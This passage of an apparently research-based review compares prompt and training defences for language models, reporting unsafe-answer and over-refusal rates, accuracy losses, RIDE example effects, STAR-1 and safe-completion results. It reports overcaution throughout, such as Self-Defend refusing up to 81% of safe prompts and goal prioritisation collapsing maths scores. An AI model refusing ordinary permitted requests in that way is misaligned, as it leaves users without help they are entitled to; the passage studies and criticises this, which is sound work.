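| Qwen2-7B | 8.0 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.4 | 7.2 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
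| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

Neither method reduced both kinds of error on any of these models. On DeepSeek and Phi, In-Context Defense reduced unsafe answers but increased over-refusal, and goal prioritisation did the same to a greater extent. On Mistral, In-Context Defense increased both errors. d′ changed little or fell, so there is no sign that the examples helped these models recognise harm. The estimates for Phi and Mistral are rough, however, because without a defence Phi refused only two safe prompts and Mistral only one.

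In-Context Defense reduced helpfulness less on everyday requests. When Zhang and colleagues sent the models 1,000 ordinary queries from Open Assistant, a collection of real conversations, the defense raised the rate of full refusals by between 0.4 percentage points (Phi) and 2.7 percentage points (Llama, from 1.6% to 4.3%).

The researchers conclude that in-context defences usually balance safety and usability better than rule-based or highly self-critical ones. Their figures support this, but partly because the alternatives did badly. Self-Defend, which makes the model examine a request before answering, let through at most 8.5% of the unsafe prompts on any model, but refused between 17% and 81% of the safe ones. The rule-based defence, which rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability, blocked about 43% to 45% of everyday queries and reduced unsafe answers by no more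 than 3.5 points. In-Context Defense looks balanced by comparison because it had little effect on either safety or usability.

### Accuracy and length

Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on three of the models. Each cell below gives the percentage correct with no defence, then with In-Context Defense, then with goal prioritisation.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
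| GSM8K, school maths | 81 / 81 / 8 | 55 / 54 / 48 | 80 / 78 / 2 |
| IFEval, checkable instructions | 75 / 74 / 48 | 51 / 53 / 37 | 54 / 56 / 45 |
| MMLU-Pro, health | 53 / 36 / 7 | 42 / 43 / 16 | 49 / 48 / 7 |
| MMLU-Pro, law | 31 / 31 / 9 | 24 / 23 / 14 | 31 / 28 / 9 |
| MMLU-Pro, maths | 48 / 46 / 11 | 26 / 25 / 13 | 56 / 55 / 11 |

With In-Context Defense, 14 of the 15 scores stayed within about three points of the original. The exception, Llama's score on health questions, fell by 17.5 points. Refusals might explain the drop, because questions about drugs and disease are closer than algebra questions to the subjects a model refuses, but the paper doesn't break down the errors by type.

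The losses with goal prioritisation are too large to come only from reduced ability. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so several of these scores are no better than guessing, and Qwen went from solving 80% of the school maths problems to 2%. The prompt asks for thoughts and a final response, and a scoring program not written to handle that format may fail to find the answer. If so, these figures overstate the harm to users who read the whole response. A product that passes the model's answers to other software could still fail in the same way.

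The two prompts also differ greatly in length:

| Model | Tokens added, In-Context Defense | Tokens added, goal prioritisation | Change in response length, In-Context Defense | Change in response length, goal prioritisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 49 | 777 | −7% | −30% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 49 | 850 | −3% | −13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 | 744 | −19% | −2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 52 | 746 | −7% | −2% |
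| Gemma-2-9B | 52 | 763 | −16% | −16% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 47 | 809 | −30% | −22% |

One short refusal pair takes about 50 tokens. All six models responded slightly or considerably faster with the pair, because they wrote less and writing a token takes much longer than reading one. Mistral's response time fell by 30%.

Mistral's responses to everyday queries were 30% shorter on average, which may make them less helpful. Full refusals of these queries rose by only 1.5 points, far too little to explain the drop, so most of it must come from shorter answers. A two-sentence refusal in the prompt may lead the model to write briefly in general. Short answers can be better than long ones, but neither an accuracy benchmark nor a count of refusals would show whether they left out something the user needed.

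### How examples change the quality of answers

Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *RIDE*, measured these subtler effects one example at a time. They had a base model answer a request q, first alone and then with an example c in the prompt, and a judging model scored both answers for helpfulness, factual accuracy, depth, engagement, clarity and safety. For each quality v, the effect of the example is

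δ = v(answer with c) − v(answer without c).

The example's "value impact" on that quality is the average of δ over a set of requests. The researchers used 50 requests from the test set that Lin and colleagues built for URIAL. The candidate examples were ordinary exchanges from UltraChat and refusals from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a model should decline.

The best single example for helpfulness explained how to make coffee in a French press, in numbered steps. It raised helpfulness by 0.52 but safety by only 0.01. In the best example for safety, a user asked for eight insulting comments to ruin a classmate's reputation. The assistant declined, described the harm of online harassment and suggested talking to a teacher or counsellor. This example raised safety by 1.95 and helpfulness by 0.47, nearly the same helpfulness gain as the coffee example.

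The example pairs probably make a base model more helpful by getting it to answer at all, so the gain may not carry over to a safety-trained model.

Hua and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the 20 best examples of each kind. Three of the styles were a three-part structure, greater length and a more human tone, and a "combined" style used all three. In the "refusal" style, the assistant declines and then offers useful knowledge. These are the average effects of a single example:

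| Example | Helpful | Factual | Deep | Engaging | Clear | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, original | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.19 | −0.56 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Benign, combined style | 1.69 | 1.26 | 0.74 | 1.32 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| Refusal, original | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 1.93 |
| Refusal, combined style | 0.74 | 1.05 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Refusal, refusal style | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 2.19 |

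Rewriting a benign pair improved every quality, though it barely affected safety. Rewriting a refusal to be longer, warmer and better organised made it more engaging but cut its effect on safety from 1.93 to 0.31, perhaps because the rewritten replies no longer declined clearly. A developer who rewrites refusal pairs for style should measure safety again.

The researchers next searched for good sets of three:

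| Set of examples | Helpful | Factual | Deep | Engaging | Clear | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three benign pairs, combined style | 2.04 | 1.33 | 0.96 | 1.82 | 1.16 | 0.60 |
| Two benign pairs and one refusal, all in combined style | 1.85 | 1.36 | 0.78 | 1.64 | 1.08 | 1.96 |
| Two benign pairs in combined style, one refusal in refusal style | 1.90 | 1.41 | 0.83 | 1.70 | 1.12 | 2.24 |

Hua and colleagues describe a trade-off between factuality and safety, but they use "factuality" to cover all five qualities other than safety. When a refusal replaced the third benign pair, factual accuracy itself rose, while helpfulness, depth, engagement and clarity fell slightly. With the refusal written in the refusal style, the five qualities fell by an average of 0.07 points while safety rose by 1.64.

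A refusal pair therefore seems to make a base model safer with little loss of helpfulness, but this test set has no category for borderline prompts, so the scores leave out the loss that a refusal pair is most likely to cause. For chatbots, Meade and colleagues also found a larger loss of engagement on one of their two datasets.

The study also gives some evidence that, among refusals rewritten in this style, the choice of starting candidates hardly mattered for safety. The researchers repeated the rewriting and the search with 20 randomly drawn candidates of each kind instead of the 20 best. The resulting set of two benign pairs and one refusal scored 2.23 for safety, against 2.24 for the set built from the best candidates. Starting from the best candidates did improve depth (from 0.59 to 0.83) and clarity (from 0.87 to 1.12). This isn't a test of purely random examples, since a search followed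 the random draw.

### Adding harmless requests to the examples

If over-refusal occurs because the prompt's examples show only refusals, adding benign pairs should reduce it. In the illustration with three kinds of assistant, the benign pairs were the only evidence against the assistant that refuses everything.

*The Art of Defending* (Varshney, Dolin and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct support, comparing defences on both safe and unsafe prompts. A safety instruction accompanied by examples of safe and unsafe inputs consistently made models safer and reduced unnecessary refusals. Having a model check itself also improved safety but caused extreme over-refusal, much as Self-Defend did in the newer tests. Because the prompt with examples also contained an instruction, the result doesn't show what the examples would do alone.

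Goal prioritisation also has an instruction and one example of each kind, yet it raised over-refusal on three of the five newer models, so a single benign pair doesn't guarantee that over-refusal won't rise. The harmless example in that prompt is about getting good grades, which doesn't show the model that it should answer some requests that sound dangerous. A borderline pair would, but nobody has published a comparison that adds first an unrelated benign pair and then a borderline pair to the same refusals and reports both error rates.

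Wang and colleagues made a roughly parallel comparison between Qwen3 models trained on STAR-1, a set of safety examples, and models trained on a version that also included benign data.

| Model | Safe responses, STAR-1 | Safe responses, with benign data | Over-refusal, STAR-1 | Over-refusal, with benign data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.2% | 83.1% | 22.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 84.7% | 18.9% | 15.2% |
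| Qwen3-14B | 92.6% | 88.5% | 18.8% | 15.0% |

The benign data lowered over-refusal by about four points on each model and safety by four to seven points, so it mostly made the models more willing to answer requests in general, including harmful ones. Putting benign pairs in a prompt could give better or worse results, since their effect on harmful compliance varied between models in Dai and Patel's tests.

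Wang and colleagues got much better results from reinforcement learning that rewarded the model both for responding safely and for answering sensitive but harmless prompts. Their 8B model gave safe responses to 99.0% of harmful requests and refused 4.3% of harmless ones, fewer than before any safety training. The model could also look up written safety rules when it judged them relevant. Without the extra training, access to the rules raised the share of safe responses to 96.6% but also raised refusals of harmless requests to 22.7%, so the model needed to learn when a rule applied. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with similar prompts, since the harmless training prompts came from the same collection as OR-Bench-Hard, where refusals fell the most.

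### Replacing flat refusals with safe partial answers

Another remedy is to write the examples so that, when the assistant holds back, it gives a general answer without operational detail instead of a flat refusal. Many requests are dual-use: the same information could serve a legitimate purpose or a harmful one. A flat refusal fails legitimate users, while a full answer may help people who intend harm. A general answer can often serve the legitimate users without giving much help to the others.

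OpenAI trained GPT-5 to respond in this way. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes three kinds of response: a direct answer to a harmless request, a high-level answer where detail would be dangerous, and a refusal with a reason and constructive alternatives where nothing can safely be given. During reinforcement learning, one model scores each response for safety, s, and another for helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product,

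r = h × s.

If a full answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, it earns nothing. A flat refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety earns 0.1, while a safe outline that scores 0.6 for helpfulness earns 0.6. The model therefore learns to be as useful as it can within the limits, and gains little from refusing when it could have helped.

One of OpenAI's examples is a request for the current, battery and wiring needed to set off a firework charge from a distance. The older model o3, which OpenAI had trained either to comply or to refuse, gave exact values when the request read like an engineering problem and refused when the wording sounded more suspicious. GPT-5 withheld the values even from the engineering version, but pointed to safety standards and licensed technicians and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier.

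The researchers built two models that differed only in whether they were trained to give safe completions or to refuse. Outside reviewers compared their responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. Safe-completion training also made the remaining failures less serious, reducing clearly unsafe responses by a third.

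On prompts with malicious intent, a judging model rated safe-completion responses more than one point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale, on which a flat refusal scores 1, safety education 2 and suitable alternatives 3, whether or not a person with bad intentions would want them. The gains on benign and dual-use prompts, which matter more for over-refusal, were small but significant.

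All of this evidence comes from training. A developer could write the same kinds of response into example pairs, but OpenAI didn't test that. The closest evidence from prompts comes from *RIDE*, where Hua and colleagues found that their refusal style did slightly better than the original refusals on safety (2.19 against 1.93) and helpfulness (0.51 against 0.45). Some of the original refusals already offered advice, so this result doesn't show how the style compares with flat refusals.

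If the examples in a prompt include partial answers, a base model or a small safety-trained model could also treat a sensitive request followed by some information as an example of compliance, and give more detail next time. OpenAI's training avoids this risk because a reward penalises every answer that goes too far. In a prompt, explicitly stating what each partial answer leaves out, and why, might prevent the problem. Flat refusals are less useful to the reader but less likely to prompt compliance.

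### Scoring both errors at once

Companies that compare current models have begun to combine the two error rates. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index built from five sets of tests, one of them based on OR-Bench. The index is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers, with more weight on refusals. The harmful and harmless requests concern the same types of harm, so a model can't score well by avoiding whole subjects. In one set, the harmful requests are disguised to test whether the model still refuses them.

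The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation, privacy and other areas where the right response depends on judgment or context. This makes the labels more reliable but removes many of the cases where a refusal pair is most likely to mislead a model.

When a safety prompt reduces unsafe answers but increases over-refusal, the combined score depends on how the two rates are weighted. On DeepSeek, In-Context Defense cut unsafe answers by 5.1 points and raised over-refusal by 4.9. An ordinary average of the two rates would hardly change, while an average that gave unsafe answers twice the weight would improve by about 1.8 points, even though the model had become no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Artificial Analysis prioritizes refusals of harmful requests because of how serious the harms in its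 tests are. A developer of a homework helper or a medical information service might reasonably choose different weights, and would need both rates separately to do so.
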